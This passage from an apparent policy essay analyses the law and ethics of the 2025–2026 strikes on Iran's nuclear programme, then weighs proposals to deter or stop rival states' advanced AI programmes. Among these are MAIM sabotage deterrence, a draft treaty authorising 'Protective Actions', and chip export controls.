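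According to L'Orient Today, the first strikes hit more than 100 sites, including nuclear facilities, missile factories and command posts. They also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran replied with ballistic missiles, some of which struck apartment buildings and a hospital. On 22 June American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with bunker-busting bombs that Israel did not have. Iran fired at an American air base in Qatar without causing casualties, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

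UN sanctions returned that autumn under a "snapback" procedure that the Security Council had included when it endorsed the 2015 agreement. Any party to the agreement could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a permanent member could veto that vote, no one could block the sanctions by veto. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, offering to delay the process if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks with Washington. The sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid.

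In December 2025 Iran's currency collapsed and protests spread, and in January the security forces killed thousands of people. The United States built up its forces in the region while its negotiators met the Iranians in talks mediated by Oman. On 28 February 2026, while the talks were still under way, American and Israeli aircraft struck targets across Iran and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and several other senior officials. Iran attacked Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis.

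A ceasefire in April settled nothing, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), citing a draft that American officials read to journalists, reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A week later, AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported a dispute over when inspectors would return, with Iran wanting a final agreement first. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that fighting resumed after fifteen days. Other accounts date the truce's collapse to 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships.

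By early December there was neither peace nor full-scale bombing. CBS News' *Live Updates* of 4 December reported that the blockade had turned back 163 vessels and that Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. President Donald Trump no longer thought a deal was necessary and said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. Two weeks earlier, Araghchi had repeated that Iran would keep its enriched uranium (The Korea Times, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026).

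### The claims of self-defence

Israel said in its letter to the Council about the first attack that it was acting against an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programmes. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's deputy attorney-general, Gilad Noam, told the Council that the operation was part of an armed conflict already under way, and that Israel had acted in "the last window of opportunity".

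The United States reported its own strikes in a *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) and the second attack in a *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Meletis (2026), in *The attack on Iran at the UN*, reports that both governments invoked Article 51 in March. By then the American account of the threat and the targets had changed:

| | June 2025 | February and March 2026 |
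|---|---|---|
| Right claimed | Collective self-defence of Israel | Self-defence of the United States, and collective self-defence of Israel |
| Main danger | A nuclear weapon in Iranian hands | Attacks on American forces, shipping and allies, with missiles that would shield a revived nuclear programme |
| Targets named | Three nuclear facilities | Missile sites, equipment for laying sea mines, air defences and command posts |
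| Diplomacy | Exhausted, because Iran would not negotiate in good faith | Exhausted again, for the same reason |

The targets in the last column come from the White House's 2 March report to Congress, which listed no nuclear sites among them.

The argument from a closing window is strongest in Iran's case, since Fordow lay under a mountain and the uranium stockpile was growing every month. But careful versions of the doctrine also require an enemy committed to attacking. Noam said that Iran intended to carry out its threat. The evidence was decades of calls for Israel's destruction, support for armed groups, and the missile attacks of 2024. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who replies that "vile statements" do not amount to an armed attack. The missile attacks are better evidence, but both followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officers or their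 allies. They show that Iran would retaliate, but not whether it would start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed country.

An article in *JUSTICE*, an advocacy publication and the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that if Israel and Iran were already at war, Israel would not need to show that any new attack was imminent. It holds that the rules on resorting to force govern only the start of a conflict, after which the law of armed conflict applies. The claim that the two countries were already at war has some basis in fact, because they had exchanged fire twice in 2024 and Iran had supplied weapons to groups that were fighting Israel.

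Michael Schmitt, whom Xu quotes, accepts that a right of self-defence continues while fighting is fairly continuous. But he thinks that after a lull, a state should reassess its legal basis for using force if the conflict changes as much as it did when Israel attacked the nuclear facilities. This seems right, because many hostile states have clashed before, and if every clash kept a war legally open, either side could bomb the other years later without a new justification.

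The United States stretched the idea further in its 2026 letter. It called the new war the "latest stage" of a conflict that included the strikes of June 2025, although a ceasefire had held for eight months. If those strikes were unlawful, the United States was relying on one unlawful attack to help justify another. It also argued that imminence should be judged in the light of Iran's conduct since 1979. Chatham House, a London research institute, counters in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) that past provocations do not entitle a state to armed retaliation. In its view, a state may act before it is attacked only when the enemy has prepared its forces for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. Israel and the United States had been planning the operation together for months, which suggests that both had time to consider other options.

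The American claim to be defending Israel in June 2025 depended on Israel's own claim to self-defence. Xu argues that because Israel struck first, it could not treat Iran's missiles as an armed attack that gave it, or an ally, a right of self-defence. Iran had no right to hit apartment buildings, and the United States could help to shoot those missiles down, but bombing enrichment plants did not stop any missile in flight.

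Most international lawyers who published a view considered both attacks unlawful. *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), published by Just Security, called the second a manifest breach of Article 2(4) and noted that Schmitt and two colleagues had argued the week before that neither exception in the Charter applied. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, also in Just Security and by a writer who had helped to draft similar American letters, is equally critical of the letter. Just Security's contributors have generally opposed the war, but the legal conclusion does not depend on their politics. Neither government showed that Iran had decided to attack, so neither met any test of imminence that still requires such a decision.

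### What a breach of safeguards establishes

Iran's breach meets two of the conditions for a claim of lost protection. Iran had a clear duty, because it had accepted inspections by treaty, and a board of 35 states, rather than the accuser, found the breach. The board's finding was much narrower than Israel's inference. Benjamin Netanyahu's office said the IAEA's May report on enrichment strongly reinforced Israel's view that the programme's purpose was "not peaceful" (Euronews, 2025). That report showed how fast Iran's stock of uranium was growing. The agency's separate report on the three old sites showed that Iran had hidden nuclear work in the past and was still not cooperating fully. Neither report established that Iran was making a weapon in 2025.

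Iran's enriched uranium did not in itself breach the NPT, which sets no limit on how far a member may enrich under inspection. The 2015 agreement did set a limit, but the United States left the agreement before Iran exceeded that limit. The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 restored Security Council resolutions that legally bound Iran to suspend enrichment, although Russia and China deny that they are back in force. The resolutions authorised sanctions but not force, because they were adopted under Article 41 of the UN Charter.

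By February 2026, Iran's legal position had worsened without strengthening the case for bombing it. Iran had lost any claim that enrichment was its own affair, and other states could cut its trade and freeze its assets, but they had gained no right to attack. On the day of the first attack, Grossi had reminded the board that the agency's members had long regarded armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the Charter. Israel would deny that these facilities were peaceful, but a government cannot settle that question by bombing a site that inspectors were due to examine.

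### What the intelligence agencies and the two governments said

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. When a reporter reminded Trump of the agencies' assessment in June, he said Gabbard was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one.

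On 13 June Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, possibly a few months, and that it had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon. American officials told CNN that Iran was up to three years from being able to make one and deliver it to a target. A few days into the war, Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Iran could probably have enriched enough uranium for a first bomb within a week or two. Building a crude device would have taken months, and fitting a reliable one to a missile would have taken longer. Israel and the United States differed over whether Iran had begun the last stages. Israel said it had new intelligence, but it has not shown enough for outsiders to check. Iranian engineers may have been doing research that would shorten the work if Khamenei ordered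 a bomb. Such research would increase the danger, but it would not show that he had given the order.

The evidence was very strong that Iran had the uranium, fairly strong that it could make a bomb if it chose, and weak on whether it had chosen to. Politicians had been predicting an Iranian bomb for over thirty years. There was hardly any evidence on whether Iran would use one. In its letter of June 2025, the United States responded to this gap by calling it "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a bomb unused. That may be a reason for caution, but it is not an estimate of how likely Iran was to use a bomb.

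The forecasts used to justify the second attack were weaker than those for the first. Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that could soon reach the United States, while American intelligence had estimated 2035 at the earliest. He had said that the first strikes "obliterated" the nuclear programme, and in February he said that Iran was restarting it. Even if both statements are true, a programme set back by years does not create an emergency eight months later. The claimed danger to American forces was also poorly supported. In a letter to the General Assembly, DAWN (2026) argued that Pentagon officials had undercut the claim when they briefed congressional staff on 1 March. DAWN is an advocacy group that opposed the war, but Chatham House also saw no sign of an imminent attack on American bases.

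### What talks and inspections could still have done

By June 2025 the United States and Iran had held five rounds of talks, and a sixth was due in Oman on 15 June. The talks were stuck on whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. An agreement was far from certain, and Iran was producing more enriched uranium while it negotiated. Israel could reasonably say that years of sanctions and diplomacy had not stopped the enrichment.

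Yet the alternatives to force were unusually good. Inspectors were inside Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant in Natanz on 11 June. They had verified all the 60 per cent uranium produced at Fordow since 2022, and would probably have noticed within days or weeks if Iran had begun to enrich it to weapons grade. Israel's allies also had until October to restore UN sanctions through the snapback procedure, which no ally of Iran could have blocked. They had not yet tried this lawful remedy, whereas Estmark complains that a veto has left it without one.

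A defender of the attacks could answer that inspectors only give warning, which is useless if bombers cannot reach the uranium in time. This argument is serious for Israel, which could not destroy Fordow from the air. The United States was able to, as it showed nine days later, so it could have waited for a sign that Iran was moving towards a bomb.

Necessity is even harder to show for the second attack. Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites, though it had admitted them to others, and sanctions were severely damaging its economy. According to Chatham House, the Omani mediators confirmed that Iran had made important concessions on enrichment in the Geneva talks. DAWN's letter adds that the mediator had spoken of a breakthrough the day before the bombing. Mediators have an interest in presenting their talks as a success, and the American letter accuses Iran of bad faith. But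 no forecast put an Iranian bomb or long-range missile only weeks away, so waiting to find out whether the concessions were real would have carried little risk.

### Damage, delay and missing uranium

The strikes of June 2025 did great physical damage. In the September 2025 edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA reported from satellite images that bombs had penetrated the underground halls at Natanz and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. It also reported that the strikes had destroyed or damaged workshops that made centrifuge parts and the area at Isfahan where Iran could have turned uranium into metal, a step towards making a bomb's core. Inspectors have not been able to check these findings on the ground.

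Estimates of the delay varied widely. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The director of the CIA said that rebuilding the key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching again within months. The estimates partly measured different things, since Iran could start a small enrichment plant long before it replaced everything it had lost.

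Early counts of the dead in 2025 were incomplete. Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025) cites an Iranian organisation that had recorded at least 263 civilian deaths by 19 June, and Xu gives a later figure of over 430. Iran's government eventually counted about 1,060 dead, including soldiers. Iranian missiles killed around thirty people in Israel. The war of 2026 has killed thousands across the region.

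The largest failure is that inspectors have not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since Israel attacked in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent on the day of the attack, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran must declare any transfer. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and some may have been moved before the attack. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence that Iran has used the lack of inspections to advance towards a weapon, but the IAEA cannot rule it out.

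The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains any uranium. Its inspectors were due to examine the plant on the day the bombing started. In its letter of 12 June, Iran had told the agency that the design information was ready for the inspectors at the plant, though it might still have turned them away.

Inspectors' access has shrunk further since. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports a November 2026 joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Since February, inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, and the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. In September its board had reported Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Iran, Russia and China answered that normal inspections could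 resume only when the attacks and threats ended. An Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that the United States wanted inspectors to report how well its bombs had worked. This objection is partly an excuse, because Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement, but any government under attack would worry about what inspectors might reveal.

Sources disagree about whether the second war further damaged the nuclear programme. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* reports that the war also hit nuclear sites. Iran complained of two strikes on Natanz on 1 March and one on a building 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr, according to IntelliNews' *Iran writes to UN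 Security Council over strikes on nuclear sites* (2026). The accounts are compatible if these raids were small, though a miss at Bushehr could still have spread radioactive material over the Gulf.

The result of the expected-harm test depends heavily on the uranium. Suppose, using invented figures, that an Iranian bomb would kill 500,000 people and that the strikes of 2025 removed a tenth of the danger. With about 1,100 deaths across both sides, the attack saved more lives than it took if the chance of such a bombing was above 2.2 per cent. Many people would accept that it was. But if the attack made a bomb more likely, by leaving the uranium hidden and giving Iran's rulers a stronger motive, it fails the test whatever that chance was. It is harder to show that the attacks reduced the danger than that they destroyed machines. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader,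 said in November 2026 that Iran might enrich to 90 per cent for naval propulsion, though he was not announcing a decision and Iranian politicians had made such threats before the war.

### How other states responded

Governments friendly to Washington mostly avoided the legal question. After the American strikes of June 2025, Britain told the Council that Iran's programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted to alleviate it, and that Britain had not taken part. In February 2026 Britain, France and Germany again said they had not taken part, and spoke of regional stability and civilian life. The Canadian and Australian prime ministers supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but did not say whether the action was lawful.

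The UN Secretary-General and many governments condemned the 2026 attack. But Chatham House notes that at the Security Council's emergency meeting, apart from Russia and China, only Colombia carefully framed its statement around the ban on force. Several speakers were more concerned about Iran's missile strikes on countries that had not attacked it. The Council later condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, but the United States would have vetoed any resolution condemning the attack that provoked them.

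In 1981 the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. The contrast with the reactions to the attacks on Iran suggests that states now face weaker political consequences for preventive attacks. But part of the difference has other causes. Iraq had not been accused of any breach, and Iran had few friends even among its neighbours. Canada and the European states also depend on American protection, and Just Security's article on the reactions points out that they had reason to fear punishment for speaking up.

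The attacks have probably changed the law less than the politics. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends its conduct by citing the rule's own exceptions tends to confirm the rule. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, not a new right to destroy dangerous programmes, and the states that stayed silent did not recognise such a right. Iran's Mission to the United Nations rejected the American justification within three days in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), so there was no general acceptance either.

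That offers little reassurance if governments can call any long-standing enemy an imminent threat without objection, because Article 51 would then keep its wording but rule out very little. Chatham House warns that the same governments will find it harder to oppose Russian or Chinese attacks. Their own conduct is already inconsistent. Just Security notes that all five had voted that week for a resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion.

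### The moral case apart from the law

Defenders of the attacks can concede most of the legal argument against them and still say that attacking was right. Iran's rulers had called for Israel's destruction for over four decades, armed the groups that fought it, and fired missiles at its cities. On this view, it would be perverse to let such a government assemble the means to kill a million people just because nobody could prove that it had set a date for an attack.

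Iran fits Luban's exception for rogue states better than Velda does, because Iran has an ideology of hostility, a violent record and a growing capacity. Luban allows only the likely victim to attack, so his exception could cover Israel but not the United States, and force would still have to be necessary. Reichberg and Syse deny that fear of a future attack is ever a just cause. The best moral case is therefore for an Israeli attack in June 2025 confined to the enrichment plants, and it depends on intelligence about weapon-building that Israel has not let others test.

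Israel's attack also targeted people. In its letter, Israel listed "key individuals" among the targets, and its aircraft killed nuclear scientists in their homes, along with relatives and neighbours. The families did not share responsibility for an unjust threat, even if some of the scientists did.

By 2026 the United States had added aims concerning missiles, shipping and the safety of its forces, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. The argument about shipping was especially weak, because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in response to the attack. Missiles are a real danger to Israel, but many states have them, and a right to destroy a rival's conventional weapons before they are used would permit most of the wars the Charter was written to prevent.

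The killings in January provided a humanitarian argument for the war. They were an atrocity and, like the repression in Kosovo, were visible to outsiders. Chatham House thinks they probably did not reach the threshold for military intervention, which it reserves for cases such as mass extermination or enforced starvation. Some would set the threshold lower. Chatham House's point about timing is more persuasive, because an intervention has to protect people who are still in danger, and the worst of the killing was over by the end of February. Trump had told protesters in January that help was on its way. If that encouraged people to face the security forces, the United States had a duty to them, but air strikes on missile sites six weeks later did not fulfil it.

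Khamenei is the easiest of the dead to call liable. He commanded the armed forces, and his government had killed thousands of its own people. Chatham House says that an authoritarian ruler so closely involved in directing a war may be a lawful target once it has begun, but that does not justify starting a war to kill him. Killing him also risked making an Iranian bomb more likely, because American intelligence had based its judgement that Iran was not building one partly on his refusal to authorise it. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the foreign inspectors who might have noticed a change of policy can now visit only a power station.

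## Proposals to stop another state's advanced AI programme

A government that wants to stop another state's AI programme has much less to rely on than governments had with Iran, which had signed a treaty and had uranium that inspectors could measure. No global treaty bans the work, private companies do most of it, and the leading ones are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. The fear is of superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Some think the first state to build it could dominate the rest, which would make the programme resemble Velda's bomb. Others think nobody could control it, so the danger would be unintended, as with Kestria's bacterium.

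### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project, or threaten to. Since the great powers can all do this to one another, each has a reason not to try for dominance. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and describes a ladder of measures:

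1. A state spies on rival projects to learn how far they have got.
2. It sabotages them covertly.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply.
4. It attacks data centres physically, though the paper thinks this would probably be unnecessary.
5. It threatens targets unrelated to AI, or widens the conflict.

The paper denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and compares itself to studies of nuclear deterrence, which analysed a danger without calling for nuclear war. It says that AI projects are vulnerable and that states can already disrupt them, and it predicts that governments will threaten to do so. But it also recommends ways to keep those threats stable, such as explaining the escalation ladder to rivals in advance and building data centres away from cities. Deterrence works only if a state seems ready to carry out its threat, so recommending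 that states maintain MAIM comes close to recommending that they prepare for sabotage.

The Cold War comparison also obscures a legal difference: under mutual assured destruction, states threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which they could at least present as self-defence, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to strike first at people developing AI. Spying does not meet the *Nicaragua* test for prohibited intervention, because it coerces nobody, but serious sabotage and air strikes would be preventive force. A government that published its escalation ladder would probably breach the Charter's ban on threats of force before it attacked anything.

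### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this arrangement a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and lists what it would need. States must draw clear red lines that they can monitor, and they must be able and willing to disrupt a project that crosses one. Security at the leading projects must be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work, a level that a company could hardly aim for.

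*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that a rival's AI programme is hard to monitor. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the chips are computing, so a government might miss the decisive project or attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. American analysts misjudged the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes even though they knew the exact dimensions, and they would have less to examine with software.

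*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, because a leader who doubts that rivals would attack will go ahead anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks.) The paper also predicts that any such regime would be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. But it does not reject deterrence outright, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and slower development would leave more time to solve technical safety problems.

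The most damaging criticism of MAIM is that sabotage probably won't work, as the title of Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* says. A threat that probably won't work could still provoke a war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to such critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures would make this less dangerous. It also argues that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes the problem will go away if it isn't discussed, but it doesn't show that deterrence is the best option, because governments can affect how much their rivals trust them.

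*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Another alternative, which RAND, an American research organisation, calls AGI Rideout, would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without slowing progress. AGI Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so a government that followed both would be protecting its own data centres while asking rivals to leave theirs exposed.

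### Why a race might invite attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also predict attacks, but they reason from the premises of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished. They might use cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

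Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race could avoid this danger and find none reassuring. Rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or rivals might expect to win, but then they must be close behind, which leaves no time for safety. Racing also gains little if rivals can steal the research, and preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

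An attack would still require some unusual beliefs. According to a RAND report quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a government's leaders would have to believe that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. Researchers disagree widely about how large that risk is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette's work at the low end.

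All this concerns what a government might do out of fear of a rival's growing strength, which was also Sparta's reason for war. Walzer's test would also require a manifest intent to injure. Katzke and Futerman cite two pieces of evidence that might worry Beijing, but both fall far short of a government's decision to attack. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

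Katzke and Futerman argue that states can escape the race because each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back if *p* is above one in nine. This threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 points, a state should hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too, and at 10 points or more it would race however much it trusted the other side.

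Trust therefore has to come partly from limiting what a state could gain by winning the AI race. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. Public promises would be weak evidence, because the gains from breaking them might be enormous and a later government might have different aims. Measures that made such threats difficult or impossible would be more convincing, though some depend on technology that does not yet exist. Full reassurance may not be needed, since a rival that is unsure whether AI can deliver dominance has less reason to start a war. A state that attacked without first seeking such commitments would struggle to show that force was necessary.

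### The draft agreement and Article XII

MAIM leaves each government to enforce its own red lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns for a halt because it thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

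The draft forbids anyone to train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10²². It also bans groups of more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and restricts research that would make AI more capable. The draft estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.

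Article XII covers what happens if somebody ignores the limits. It authorises "Protective Actions" on these terms:

| Question | The draft's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any member state |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" of prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence, under way or imminently intended |
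| After what steps? | Measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies |
| By what means? | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military attacks on AI hardware and facilities |
| Within what limits? | The action must be necessary and proportionate, limit civilian harm where practical, and not aim at territory, resources or a change of regime |
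| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the activities have ended, when the target gives up or destroys the equipment, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed |
| Who checks? | The attacker publishes its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews the action |

Some of these safeguards are better than any that restrained the attacks on Iran. A government that has published its conditions for stopping will find it harder to add new aims later, as the United States did in 2026. Under the treaty, the accusing state could also draw on inspectors, declared data centres and protected whistleblowers.

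The safeguards on evidence and review are weaker. "Credible evidence" could mean a standard well below "more likely than not", which is low for an air strike. The review comes after the attack, and the attacker can skip the earlier steps by declaring an emergency. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for inspections and amendments. If it also needs consensus for reviews, either country could block a finding against itself. A state that attacked by mistake might face sanctions or lose some of its own AI hardware, but the draft, unlike Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, does not make it compensate its victims.

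Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But training an AI model isn't an armed attack, and a company that loses control of one hasn't decided to attack anyone. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents, but these show only that governments take such action, not that it is lawful. They argue more convincingly for making the terms on force explicit, saying that other agreements leave them implicit and that written terms both strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to identify.

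### States that never signed

Article XII works as advance consent by the treaty's members, and it faces the same difficulties as Koplow's disarmament treaty. States that never joined have not given this consent, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The draft refers to non-members acting "in violation of" its articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty it has not accepted.

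Members would also promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression. That promise would not bind the target or any ally outside the agreement. If members bombed the target's data centres, the target could call this an armed attack and defend itself. A treaty that nearly every state had joined might in time lead to a rule of customary law, but a state that had objected from the start could claim to be exempt.

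The draft also tries to bind states that withdraw. A departing member must give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The drafters cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, so the case does not show that members of a treaty can keep enforcing it against a state that has withdrawn.

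If the United States and China had already agreed to stop superintelligence, two of the most likely vetoes in the Security Council would be gone. The two states could then ask the Council to declare such projects a threat to the peace and make their agreed limits binding on all states, which would be better than acting without a mandate. The Council did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still refuse, but a coalition that failed to persuade them would have trouble claiming to represent the world.

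Article XII would mainly affect weaker states, because nobody could bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking nuclear war. For members, Scher and colleagues mention other options that the draft omits. Each power could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or the members could place important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it. These measures need consent and might fail, but they would stop the machines without killing anyone, so they meet the test of necessity better than an air strike.

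### Export controls on chips

States already use export controls against foreign AI programmes. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States tightened them a year later but has since partly relaxed them. In 2025 it blocked sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, then allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 25 per cent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case.

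American policy had become more permissive, but sales recovered little. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre sales to China. Beijing had also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, partly to help its own manufacturers.

US controls on chip exports to China are probably lawful, as most refusals to trade are, although China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in 2022 and the United States answered that they protect its national security. They kill nobody, and the United States can lift them. But they are an odd way to stop a dangerous programme, because the United States isn't trying to end the development of advanced AI, which its own companies lead. A government that allows chip sales in return for a share of the revenue also cannot easily claim that the buyer threatens humanity. Beijing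 may see the controls as part of an American bid for dominance, which rivals would try to sabotage according to MAIM.

The controls on chips have not kept China far behind, though the gap might have been smaller without them. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped. Any limit on hardware also becomes less effective over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. The draft restricts research to slow this trend, but papers and ideas are much harder to control than chips.

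### Companies, governments and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

A foreign government may not distinguish between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Such contracts are relevant evidence about a programme's purpose, but a company's conduct is not automatically that of the state. The obvious first step is to ask the state to regulate the company.

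The people at risk in an attack are mostly civilians. A technician who replaces cooling pumps in a data centre contributes to a model's training about as much as the cleaner contributed to Velda's reactor. The engineers who design the models bear more responsibility, particularly those who continue despite believing their work could kill everyone. McMahan would still ask whether they are responsible for an unjust threat, and many of them think they are making the technology safer than their competitors would. Even a strike on an empty data centre could do serious harm, because it may also run hospital records and payment systems.

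A government could try to invoke the counterterrorism doctrine that allows force in states "unwilling or unable" to stop attackers on their territory. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, examines how the doctrine would apply to terrorists who use AI as a weapon. She predicts that the poorest countries will be least able to prevent such attacks from their territory and so will most often lose their protection against force. She mainly proposes dropping "unable" from the doctrine, so that a government that tries and fails to stop an attack would keep its protection. She also wants more regulation of AI and investment in defences against it.

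The proposal protects poor states but might leave victims with no remedy against a group that its host cannot control. The doctrine does not cover a company that is training a model, because the company has attacked nobody. If governments extended it to dangerous research, her worry would apply even more, because a small country that rents land to foreign data centres may have few experts who can tell what the machines are doing.

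### What the forecasts can support

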